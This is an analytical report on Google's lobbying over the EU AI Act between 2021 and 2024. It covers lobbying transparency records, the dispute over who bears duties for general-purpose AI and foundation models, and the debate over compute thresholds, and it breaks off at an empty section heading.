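# Google's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

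## How the AI Act was negotiated and how lobbying on it was recorded

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then revised it over almost three years, and it entered into force in August 2024. Google lobbied on the law throughout but did not oppose having one, and it publicly welcomes "proportional, risk-based regulations such as the EU AI Act". It disagreed with lawmakers about what the law should cover and who should bear its obligations.

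Those details mattered a great deal to Google. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory ("the Observatory"), quotes the company describing itself to the Commission in private as an "AI first company", with AI "driving all their products". The Commission had designed its proposal around specific uses of AI, so a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can look up its duties. But Google also builds large models that other companies adapt to their own purposes. If a recruitment firm builds its ranking tool on a Google language model, either the recruitment firm alone is responsible for the tool, or Google is responsible for the part it supplied, to this customer and to every other. The 2021 proposal had no rule written for that case, and much of Google's later lobbying was about which of these the law should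 require.

### The four levels of risk

The proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and rewarding or penalising them for it. The second level covered high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, only had to be transparent, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, counted as minimal risk, for which the Commission only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Schyns gives an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of all AI systems would be high-risk.

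Before a company could sell a high-risk AI system, it had to set up a risk-management process covering the system's whole life, check the quality of the training and test data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It also had to give customers usable instructions, design the system so that a person could oversee it, and reach a suitable standard of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system then needed a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, which the company could carry out itself for most high-risk uses. A company that followed an official European technical standard would be presumed to comply.

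Several of these duties depend on the company knowing what its system is for. A company can test a hiring tool's data for bias against older applicants, but it is much less clear what that test would involve for a model that may be used to rank applicants or translate menus.

Under the AI Act, a provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Early drafts called the deployer the "user", which is likely to mislead because the term meant, for example, an employer running a hiring tool, not a job applicant or someone typing into a chatbot.

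General-purpose AI is AI that can serve many different uses, and the Commission's proposal had no category for it. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". The Council added "general purpose AI systems" to its first compromise text in November 2021. In 2023 Parliament instead used the term "foundation models", which it took from a Stanford University paper, for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The final law mainly uses the term "general-purpose AI models". A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. Google's chatbot Bard, for example, was a system built around a language model. Google was therefore writing about much the same technology when it discussed general-purpose systems in 2022 and foundation models in 2023.

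### From proposal to law

Companies could lobby on the AI Act well before there was a text. The Commission launched its AI initiative in April 2018, set up a 52-member expert group that included Google in June, and published a White Paper with five options for regulation in February 2020. During these years, the main people to lobby were the officials of DG CNECT, the Commission department that oversaw the drafting, and the responsible commissioners and their private offices, known as cabinets. Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton presented the proposal in April 2021.

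Parliament and the Council then prepared their own versions in parallel. In the Council, diplomats from the 27 member states negotiated compromise texts drafted by the presidency, which rotates between governments every six months. France held the presidency in the first half of 2022 and the Czech Republic in the second, and the Council adopted its position in December 2022. Lobbyists needed access to the presidency because it drafted the texts. But the Council decides by qualified majority and its diplomats take instructions from their national governments, so companies also had reason to lobby ministries in Paris, Berlin and elsewhere.

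In December 2021, Parliament appointed two members to lead its work on the bill as co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats and Dragoș Tudorache of the liberal Renew group. Shadow rapporteurs followed the bill for their political groups and negotiated with the co-rapporteurs. These were the obvious members for lobbyists to meet, though any sympathetic member could table an amendment. Members had tabled thousands of amendments by the deadline in June 2022. Parliament agreed its position in June 2023.

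Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a single text in closed talks called trilogues. Only Parliament's negotiators, the Council presidency and the Commission, which is officially a neutral mediator at this stage, now worked directly on the wording. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published during the talks, reports that lobby meetings with the Commission on AI peaked in June and July 2023, straight after Parliament settled its position. It concludes that lobbyists believed the Commission could influence the outcome. That may be right, but companies also had two finished, conflicting drafts to comment on by then, which could explain the timing. National governments were still worth lobbying because the presidency needed a majority of them to support any deal. Late in the talks, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed regulating foundation models at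 all.

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. After the December deal, lobbyists could do little to change the wording, short of persuading governments to reject the whole Act. The technical standards and the code of practice, which would spell out how companies could meet their duties, had not yet been written.

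### Where the evidence comes from

No single record covers all these people. The EU Transparency Register, which the Commission and Parliament have run since 2011 and which the Council joined later, lists organisations that lobby the EU, with the budgets, staff and interests they declare themselves. *Deep Pockets, Open Doors* (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021), a study by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, reports that only 53.6 per cent of 4,559 quality checks on entries in 2019 had a satisfactory result. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl, a German group that often works with the Observatory, identifies at least 16 implausibly high budgets among the 189 corporate entries of €1 million or more. LobbyControl also suspects other large lobbies of declaring too little, and notes that the Register is still not legally binding. Even an accurate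 entry gives only one sum for all EU lobbying, so it does not show how much Google spent on the AI Act and how much on the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, which the EU was negotiating in the same years.

The Commission also publishes lists of its meetings with lobbyists. According to LobbyFacts, a database that the Observatory and LobbyControl run on official data, until 1 January 2025 these lists covered only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. After that date, they also covered other officials with management functions. A meeting between Google and the head of a drafting unit during the AI Act negotiations would therefore not have appeared on the public list.

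Parliament's record is incomplete for different reasons. When Schyns wrote in February 2023, only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings on a bill, and some of them did so only after the Observatory contacted them. Two shadow rapporteurs from the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported nothing even then. No member of that group had declared any meetings on AI, and Schyns reasonably finds it hard to believe that there were none. Assistants did not have to report their meetings. One of them told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet the staff, because "it is the assistants and the political advisors that do the drafting". If so, the public lists leave out some of the meetings that mattered most for the wording.

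A list of meetings gives at best a date, some names and a subject. To learn what Google asked for, researchers have relied on freedom of information requests. EU law gives the public a right of access to documents held by the Commission, and the Observatory has used it to obtain minutes, emails and position papers. The method is slow and the results are patchy. In *2023-10-25 Meeting with Google*, Schenk (2024) asked the Commission on LobbyControl's behalf for all documents on one meeting, almost a year after it took place and two months after the Act entered into force. The request was "partially successful". Minutes, where they exist, are an official's summary of the conversation, not a transcript. The Observatory also points out that such requests cannot force members of Parliament to disclose what lobbyists told them.

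The Council is the least transparent of the three institutions. Its diplomats did not have to declare their lobby meetings, and many member states have no register that outsiders could use to track contacts with their ministries. An EU official told Schyns anonymously that such contacts are each member state's own responsibility and belong to "the hard core of its national sovereignty". The Observatory filled part of this gap by sending requests to Sweden. Schyns obtained Council papers through Sweden's mission to the EU, and for *Byte by byte* the Swedish government released position papers that Google and Microsoft had shared with member states during the trilogues. These papers are among the best evidence of what Google wanted in 2023, but they come from only one government's files. They would not include any paper that Google gave only to the French or German government, or any argument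 it made to them by telephone.

Press leaks fill some gaps. Euractiv reported on Parliament's internal drafts, and Politico reported on a non-paper (an informal position document) in which the United States government suggested edits in August 2023. But documents leak only when someone wants to leak them, and leaks tend to concern whatever is in dispute at the time.

### The Observatory

Much of this record came through Corporate Europe Observatory, which calls itself a research and campaign group that works "to expose and challenge" the disproportionate influence of corporations on EU policy. It files the requests, compiles the meeting data with the help of the data project Parltrack, and published the Swedish documents in full, so anyone can check its quotations. It also has policy goals of its own. It petitioned for open trilogues while it reported on them, and *Byte by byte* ends by proposing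 to keep Big Tech away from lawmakers, as the tobacco industry is kept away.

The documents in Schyns's report are much more reliable than its interpretation of them. In February 2023 Schyns called strict obligations for general-purpose AI "highly unlikely" to come out of the negotiations and counted this as a victory for the tech giants. Four months later Parliament adopted duties for foundation models, and the final law has a chapter on general-purpose models. This failed prediction doesn't make the minutes and letters that Schyns quotes less reliable. Google did not answer the Observatory's request for comment on the report, so evidence of its position has to come from its own papers, its public statements and officials' notes.

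### Google's declared budget

Lobbying spending figures need the same care. *The Lobby Network* (2021), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used Register entries up to mid-June 2021 and found that Google spent more on EU lobbying than any other company or organisation, according to Euronews (2021). Google declared €5.75 million, which Kergueno and colleagues put at 360 per cent above the December 2014 level. By late 2023 the figure was €5.5 million, according to LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies*, behind Meta at €8 million and Apple and Microsoft at €7 million each. In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put Google at €4.5 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*.

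These three figures are snapshots, not a yearly series. Corporate Europe Observatory's *A ranking of lobbying activities* (2022) explains that register entries mostly describe the last completed financial year, so the first figure probably belongs to 2020, the second to 2022 and the third to 2024. The figures also do not prove a decline, because companies declare a band and the researchers take its lower end. The one band that LobbyControl spells out, Meta's, is a million euros wide, so the step from €5.75 million to €5.5 million may reflect no change in spending. LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow* reports that Google's declared lobbying staff grew over the same two years, from 5.5 full-time equivalents to 8.7. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gives a rise of 16.5 per cent in two years for the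 whole sector, although it quotes a campaigner who says Big Tech's presence has grown "exponentially", and Google's own declared budget did not rise.

The declared sums may also omit fees paid to consultancies and law firms, which companies' declared budgets do not automatically include. Transparency International EU found that 26 such firms together received between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year from Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. Google can determine its share because its *Government Relations and Interest Representation Requirements* (2023) requires consultancies that lobby for it on EU policy to report their fees every quarter.

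National registers, where they exist, cover lobbying in national capitals. In the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2022), Google's German subsidiary declared just over €3 million in lobbying spending for 2021 and between 31 and 40 people working on interest representation. The spending figure covers all German policy, so it doesn't show how much Google spent on the AI Act, and the German and EU registers count staff differently. Still, the amount declared for Germany, one of 27 member states, was more than half of what Google was declaring for lobbying the EU institutions.

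## Google's case on risk categories and general-purpose AI, 2020–2022

Google began by arguing that the EU hardly needed a new AI law. On 28 May 2020 it answered the Commission's White Paper with a 45-page submission. Foo (2020), reporting for Reuters, quotes the company's view that many existing laws were "technology neutral in nature, and thus broad enough to apply to AI". If the EU found gaps, Google wanted it to fill them with "practical, principles-based rules which build on existing legislation". The company also wanted to keep liability law unchanged and opposed mandatory requirements on training data, which it thought would clash with privacy and copyright law.

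Google wanted any AI law to be narrower in scope. Rappler reported its warning that the EU's definition of AI was too broad, and Google's own summary, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, asks for a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high-risk applications. The White Paper had suggested assessing such applications before release. Google preferred to extend regulators' existing reviews, so that a body that approves medical devices, for example, would also assess the AI inside them. For the "(probably) rare" high-risk applications that no existing regulation clearly covered, it wanted official guidance and self-assessment, perhaps with further scrutiny after launch.

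The weak point in Google's plan is the word "rare". *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains that the Commission's 2021 proposal had two main groups of high-risk systems. The first was safety components in products that already needed outside assessment, which Google's plan suits well. The second was a list of sensitive uses that affect people's fundamental rights, such as hiring. An employer that screens CVs with software has to obey discrimination law, but no regulator inspects the software before it goes on sale, so there was no existing review to extend. The Commission imposed new, binding duties on these uses, against Google's advice, but let most of the companies concerned assess themselves, as Google had wanted.

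### Who should answer for discrimination

In March 2021, a month before the proposal came out, Commission officials asked Google's lobbyists how responsibilities should differ between providers and users of AI (later called "deployers"). According to minutes obtained by the German news site netzpolitik.org and reported in *Google tells EU that users bear responsibility for discrimination*, Google replied that users should "bear the obligation not to discriminate" and should make sure they understood the systems they used. When the site asked for comment, a Google spokesperson said that companies had a clear responsibility not to build technology that is or could be discriminatory.

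A company can hold both views, since a developer and an employer can each do wrong. But only the private answer was about who should bear the legal obligation. An employer can refuse to use a tool it knows is biased, but to know this it has to test the tool or rely on the developer's disclosures.

Google filed its comments on the proposed AI Act on 15 July 2021. The entry in *Policy perspectives*, Google's list of its policy filings, gives only a title and a date, so it doesn't show what the company asked for on the definition of AI, the high-risk list or self-assessment. Google's *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, filed the same month, shows part of its thinking. It opposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. Google objected that developers could then be liable for problems "they had no awareness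 of or influence over". Its example was an operator who mistranslates medical advice by using an automatic translation system not intended for medical purposes.

In the same filing, Google argued that the AI Act's requirements on documentation, transparency and information for users would remove most of the need to change another law to make it easier for victims to prove their case. A year earlier, it had thought existing laws were broad enough to cover AI, but now it was relying on a planned one. The argument works only if someone in the supply chain can meet those requirements, and in 2022 Google told the Commission that some of them might be impossible to meet for general-purpose systems.

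### General-purpose AI enters the text

The French presidency of the Council proposed requirements for general-purpose AI in the first half of 2022. According to Schyns, these were lighter than the rules for high-risk systems and relied on "internal control", meaning that providers would assess their own systems. Minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May 2022 record that some national governments welcomed the proposal, while others thought that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission, which had earlier seen no need even to define general-purpose AI, now supported a definition.

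Google had set out its position publicly the month before. Marian Croak, the vice president who led its work on responsible AI, spoke at a Politico event that Google sponsored. Co-rapporteur Brando Benifei and shadow rapporteur Axel Voss were also on the programme. Croak said that "the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" needed "to be better distinguished". Schyns takes this to mean that only the companies that adapt a general-purpose model should have to comply. The quoted words are vaguer than that and would also be consistent with wanting heavier duties for Google.

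Google was more specific in private, telling the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". It also worried that lawmakers would add too many criteria for assessing risk or lengthen the list of high-risk uses. "Completely" looks like an exaggeration, because the French rules were lighter than the rules for high-risk uses. But they would have given Google duties where the Commission's proposal had given it none.

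Google made its case most fully in "Feedback on general purpose AI systems", a paper of 11 July 2022 that it sent to the Commission and the Observatory later obtained. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes the paper's central claim, that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and, because their providers do not intend them for any particular use, "not themselves high-risk". Google added that treating them as high-risk could harm consumers and hamper innovation. Schyns quotes another passage, in which Google said the rules for data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

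Together with Croak's remarks and the minutes, the paper gives an argument of roughly this form:

1. The risk of an AI system comes from the use that someone makes of it.
2. A general-purpose system has no intended purpose, so it is not high-risk in itself.
3. The provider of a general-purpose system cannot meet the high-risk duties in practice.
4. The duties therefore belong to whoever adapts or deploys the system for a high-risk use.

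### Does the risk come from the use?

Google could cite the Commission's own approach, which classified a system by its intended purpose. Classifying by purpose also makes good sense, because a model that only translates menus cannot deprive anyone of a job.

But a harm that occurs in use can originate in training. If a model learns from its training data to associate senior posts with men, every hiring tool built on it may inherit that bias, even though applicants are harmed only when an employer uses it to rank CVs. More than 50 institutions and experts made this their main objection to exempting general-purpose AI in an open letter published by the AI Now Institute in April 2023. One signatory, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Perrigo that an exemption would spare companies "who make extraordinarily important choices about how these models are shaped". Supporters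 of regulation also argued that only the developers have real insight into how the models are trained.

A firm that fine-tunes a Google model, which means training it further on the firm's own data, also shapes what the model does and may introduce a bias that Google never sees. But the firm still starts from a model Google built. So even if the use of a system should decide when the strict duties begin, that does not mean the company closest to the use should bear all of them.

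### Does a general-purpose system lack a purpose?

Google was right under the proposal's own terms, because a system that nobody intends for hiring is not a hiring system. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, made much the same observation to Perrigo, saying that large language models "don't have an inherent use case". But Toner was describing a fault in the law, since a statute that sorts AI by use is hard to apply to a product with no particular use. Lawmakers can respond by exempting the product or by changing the statute.

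The Greens and the Left in Parliament drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Schyns reports that their amendments would have made a system high-risk if its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate". That seems a poor rule, because it would put a model that people mostly use to write emails under the same duties as software that screens job applicants.

A different defect of Google's version is that it lets the provider decide what its system is for. If a system with no stated purpose isn't high-risk, a provider can avoid the category by not stating one. An industry letter that Microsoft co-signed in 2022 said that providers cannot "exhaustively guess and anticipate" what others will build on their software. That is no doubt true, but the high-risk list was finite, so a provider only had to ask whether its system was likely to end up in one of the listed uses. It is fairly obvious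 that a language model is likely to be used for CV screening, for example.

Google had already shown that it could assess possible uses of its technology in advance. Its 2018 principles, which it cites in its White Paper summary, name areas where it will not design or deploy AI, such as mass surveillance. In the March 2021 meeting, it called emotion recognition in job interviews "highly sensitive" and in need of strong safeguards.

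### Can the provider comply?

Google's claim that compliance would be "difficult or impossible" is most convincing on human oversight. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes the proposal's aim that the person overseeing a system should "fully understand the capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system". For a hiring tool, this means designing a screen that shows a recruiter why an applicant came last and lets the recruiter overrule the result. Google cannot design that screen for a product another company has not yet invented, but it can give the screen's designer the description they need of its model's limitations.

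Google can likewise meet some data governance requirements but not others. It can't check whether its training data represent applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal if it doesn't know that anyone will use the model on them. But Google, unlike its customers, knows or can find out what it trained the model on. On transparency, a provider can hardly write instructions for every possible product, but it can report how it tested the model and where the model did badly.

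The amendments that Schyns collected from Parliament suggest that even politicians close to Google's position thought the original providers of general-purpose systems could meet some of the requirements. The liberal Renew group wanted these providers to comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party added risk management, data governance and transparency. Its list included two of the three sets of rules that Google had called difficult or impossible, but not the third, human oversight. Only the conservative ECR group proposed that general-purpose systems should not, by themselves, fall under the regulation. In a non-paper of September 2022, the US government said that applying the risk-management duties to every general-purpose provider would be "in some cases impossible". This is easier to defend than Google's claim because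 it allows that compliance is possible in other cases.

### Can anyone else comply?

Even if Google could not meet the duties, its customers might not be able to either. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made this point in a policy brief, arguing that placing the key obligations solely on either the original provider or whoever adapts the system "does not work for GPAI", since each controls only part of what matters.

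Small firms had the most to lose from an exemption for Google, because they would bear the costs. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech companies had asked some firms in the Alliance's network to sign an industry letter against the general-purpose proposals. The Alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms or start-ups. An exemption would also be less efficient, since Google can document a model once, while a thousand customers would each have to investigate it from outside, and would do it less well. But duties for Google could also affect its customers, since it could raise prices, or forbid high-risk uses altogether and leave a small firm looking for another model.

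The industry argued that contracts could settle the matter. DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted responsibilities to go to "the right actor in the AI value chain" and companies to be free to arrange this between themselves. Contracts have an advantage over legislation, because a hiring firm and a hospital need different information from Google and can each ask for it. They can add to a legal duty to share information but are a poor substitute for one, because a start-up with ten employees will probably have to accept Google's standard terms, and a rejected job applicant is not a party to the contract.

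### What the Council adopted and what it postponed

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Against Google's advice, it accepted that some requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose systems that may be used in them, but it did not decide how. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the Commission would settle this later in an implementing act, a detailed measure made under powers that the law grants. The Commission would first have to hold a consultation and assess the likely impact, taking account of factors including technical feasibility, an issue Google had raised in July.

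Schyns calls this kicking the can down the road by at least a year and a half. The delay would have given Google another chance to argue that compliance was impossible. But the Council had rejected the view that general-purpose providers should have no such duties, and the later process was to decide what those duties would be.

Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council also narrowed the definition of AI to systems developed through machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Google had asked for a narrower definition in 2020, but this one did little to help its most valuable products, because large language models are built with machine learning and were still covered.

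### A CV-screening tool under four sets of rules

Suppose a small software firm uses a Google language model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, then sells it to employers. This use is high-risk in all four versions of the rules, so the versions differ in who has to do what.

| Rules | Google | The small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No high-risk duties | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
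| Google's request, July 2022 | No high-risk duties | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Council text, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would decide later | The duties of a high-risk provider for the finished tool |
| Final law, 2024 | Documentation of the model and a public summary of its training content; cooperation in some cases | The duties of a high-risk provider for the finished tool, with Google's documentation to rely on |

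Mozilla reads the Commission's proposal as giving all the provider's responsibilities to any firm that adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose. A small firm could have met some of these well. For example, it could test a CV-ranking tool built on Google's model by entering pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and comparing the rankings, without seeing Google's training data. If older applicants ranked lower, the firm could fine-tune the model or abandon the product, but it could find out from Google what had gone wrong only if Google chose to help.

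Google's request leads to the same division of work as the Commission's proposal. The company was therefore defending the original text against the Council's additions, so its lobbying in 2022 looks rather less radical than the Observatory's talk of "carve-outs" suggests. However, it was still asking lawmakers to keep a gap they had noticed by then.

Under the Council text, the small firm would have been responsible for the tool, and Google for whichever requirements the Commission decided to apply to the underlying system. Neither company could have known what those requirements would be until the Commission decided.

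The final law leaves the high-risk duties with the small firm but gives Google separate duties for the model. Google has to publish a summary of the training content and supply documentation that the small firm can largely rely on. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out that the firm does not have to document a web-scale training set item by item, and that the Act expects a written agreement between the two companies. The Act therefore keeps the industry's contracts but adds duties that Google cannot avoid by contract. An employer that uses the tool must keep the logs and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them, according to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025).

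The position differs a little if the small firm turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a CV screener. The firm then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider must cooperate with it, a duty that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also finds in the Act as amended this year. Under an exception in the 2024 text, Google would owe no cooperation if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that such a ban would make the product less useful and so less attractive to customers. It also doubts that the downstream firm could meet all its obligations even with the original provider's help, an objection left unanswered in Google's argument.

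### The filter for listed uses

The final law also lets a provider declare that a system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the high-risk list, if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, so a tool that ranks applicants from their CVs would normally remain high-risk. The exemption is consistent with Google's 2020 requests for a more nuanced definition and for self-assessment, but those requests are not evidence that Google asked for it.

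The small firm in the example still has time to prepare. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

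## Google's case on foundation models in the 2023 trilogues

Parliament's position of June 2023 would have given Google duties that did not depend on what its customers did with its models. Under Article 28b, every provider of a foundation model would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the involvement of independent experts. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (Drake and Peets, 2023) also describes a duty to supply documentation that downstream companies could use. Providers of generative models such as the one behind ChatGPT would have had to make clear that AI had produced the output and publish a summary of the copyright-protected data used in training. Parliament also wanted reporting on environmental impact. Corporate Europe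 Observatory cites a Stanford University study which found that providers largely did not meet Parliament's requirements, with especially low scores on copyright and energy.

### The Spanish presidency's tiers

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile Article 28b with the Council's text, which regulated general-purpose systems instead of models. On 17 October it sent member states the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which planned three sets of duties.

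| Tier | What it covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models able to perform a wide range of tasks competently | Document and evaluate the model, inform downstream companies and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Models beyond the current state of the art | The duties above, plus external red-teaming, risk assessment and mitigation, and checks by independent auditors |
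| General-purpose systems "at scale" | Systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | External red-teaming, risk assessment and mitigation |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails or how someone could misuse it. In the presidency's version, a new AI Office would vet the outside testers and receive their results.

The presidency admitted that nobody yet had the tools to measure which models were "very capable", so it proposed using training compute as a proxy. A model trained with more than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), still to be decided, would count as very capable unless its provider could show otherwise. The AI Office could also add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from scientists. The Future Society, a policy group that the Observatory cites, estimated that about ten providers would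 fall into this tier, including Google. A popular chatbot built on the same model could also put Google in the at-scale tier.

### Google's September paper

Google had already sent member states a paper in early September. Its text is not easy to find, but the Observatory quotes the main request, that the law should focus "only on the most capable foundation models", and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses".

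Under this proposal, Google would have had obligations for a model only if it was both highly capable and put to a high-risk use. That would have excluded a hiring tool built on a mid-sized model. It would also have excluded a very capable model that helped someone write malware, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and education but not writing malware. The proposal would therefore have missed much of the risk that made lawmakers interested in the most capable models.

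The Observatory also quotes Google's objections to specific requirements, but does not always say which Google paper they come from. Google wanted transparency rules to cover only "deep fakes", which would have excluded most chatbot text. It opposed environmental reporting and called copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement".

Google had a point about the difficulty of complying. Parliament's wording seemed to require developers to separate copyrighted web pages from the rest, which is hard to do across billions of pages because copyright arises automatically, without registration. The claim that the requirement was unnecessary is harder to defend. Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, argued that publishers could already refuse to let developers use their work, and mentioned a new Google tool for doing so. But publishers who opt out need some information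 about the training data to tell whether a developer respected their choice.

### Which tier Google rejected

Google answered the presidency's plan in mid-October with *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The paper recommended rejecting the tier for "general purpose systems at scale". For foundation models, it offered a fallback: "If an additional tier is required", lawmakers should base it on performance. The Observatory reports that Google wanted the plan's tier for the most capable models "to be rejected by the trilogue negotiators", but the paper does not ask for that.

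The words "by the trilogue negotiators" do not appear in the paper either. The Observatory more likely attached the request to the wrong tier than used another version of the paper, because its sentence also mentions Google's comparison with crash tests for cars, which is in this version.

The Observatory described Google's preferred outcome more accurately. Google's first choice was to limit binding rules to general-purpose systems in high-risk applications, and to have the Commission work with industry and AI experts to draw up a code of practice for the most advanced models. It accepted a performance-based tier only if lawmakers insisted on one, and even then it wanted "voluntary codes or similar fora" to decide which models were in scope.

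Google had changed its position since 2022, when it argued that general-purpose systems had no purpose and so could not be high-risk in themselves. It now wrote that the Act should "remain open to certain non use-specific risks", meaning risks that arise from a model's capabilities regardless of its intended use.

### Google's objections to counting compute, users and data

Google's main objection to training compute was that it is a poor indicator of safety. The company gave the hypothetical example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP. One is safer because its developer checks the data for errors and bias, tests the model continuously and keeps evaluating it after release, while the other developer does much less.

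Google added that compute does not reliably predict performance either, because architecture, training methods and data also matter. It pointed to small models that did surprisingly well, such as Mistral 7B, and linked to a 2022 study by its own DeepMind laboratory, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The study partly supports the claim. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on roughly the same compute because it trained on more data. Google also cited a technique called LoRA, which is a poor example because it reduces the computing resources needed to adapt an existing model, not the compute used to train the original.

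On user numbers, Google argued that a system with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while another may have millions of users who use it for trivial tasks. Providers also learn the number of users only after release, and a model built into many companies' products has no obvious user count. As for dataset size, a model trained on a small dataset can be badly biased, and a developer can fine-tune a model trained on a large one for riskier uses.

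These arguments show that none of the three quantities measures risk. But the presidency mostly wanted to use compute to decide which models needed a risk assessment. In Google's example, both models would cross the threshold, so both developers would have to assess their models, and the assessments would reveal which one was unsafe. Google needed to show that a compute threshold would select the wrong models for scrutiny, and its example does not address that.

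A compute threshold will miss a small but dangerous model, so Google was right to warn against relying on "any threshold of compute alone". The presidency had not proposed that, however, since its proposal also let the AI Office designate models below the threshold.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, a practical advantage that Google did not discuss. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Performance tests can be run only once there is a model to test, which is too late for precautions that need to be in place before the model is finished, such as protecting it from theft.

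During the trilogues, RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, wanted a category of frontier models "initially defined by compute-based thresholds", with an AI Office to set the thresholds and coordinate evaluations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also defend compute as a first filter, but argue that it should not determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is closer to Google's position and argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

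Later developments have strengthened part of Google's case. Developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when it responds, which a count of training compute leaves out. A fixed threshold also catches more models every year as large training runs become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them will be well behind the best models of that year. This is a good reason to update the threshold regularly, though it does little to justify having no threshold.

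### The crash-test comparison

Google preferred to classify models by how they perform in tests. It wrote, "Think of crash tests for cars instead of assessing details of their production". Tests of the finished model reflect the developer's safety work, unlike measures of training compute, and they can find a dangerous capability in a small model.

The tests barely existed. Google itself called benchmarks and evaluations "still very nascent" and said that any capability measures fixed in law would already be out of date. If lawmakers had followed its advice in 2023, the tier would have covered no models until experts and companies agreed on the tests.

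Google also conceded that capabilities "remain different from risk or impact on fundamental rights", since a less capable model may be more dangerous in a high-risk use. This was also its objection to using compute. Performance is probably a better proxy for risk than compute, but a provider can influence the result by choosing an easy benchmark or making little effort to draw out the model's capabilities.

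The comparison with cars also supports Google's case less than it seems to. Carmakers have to crash-test a new model before they sell it, and in the EU an independent technical service normally carries out or witnesses the tests. Google opposed compulsory testing before launch and compulsory testing by outsiders.

Google later used both capability and compute in its own safety work. It describes its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models, as "built around capability thresholds". But under the first version, published in May 2024, Google also planned to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better algorithms. Google would thus use capability to decide what to do about a model and compute to help decide when to test it, which is fairly close to the arrangement the presidency had proposed.

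### Testing, trade secrets and watermarks

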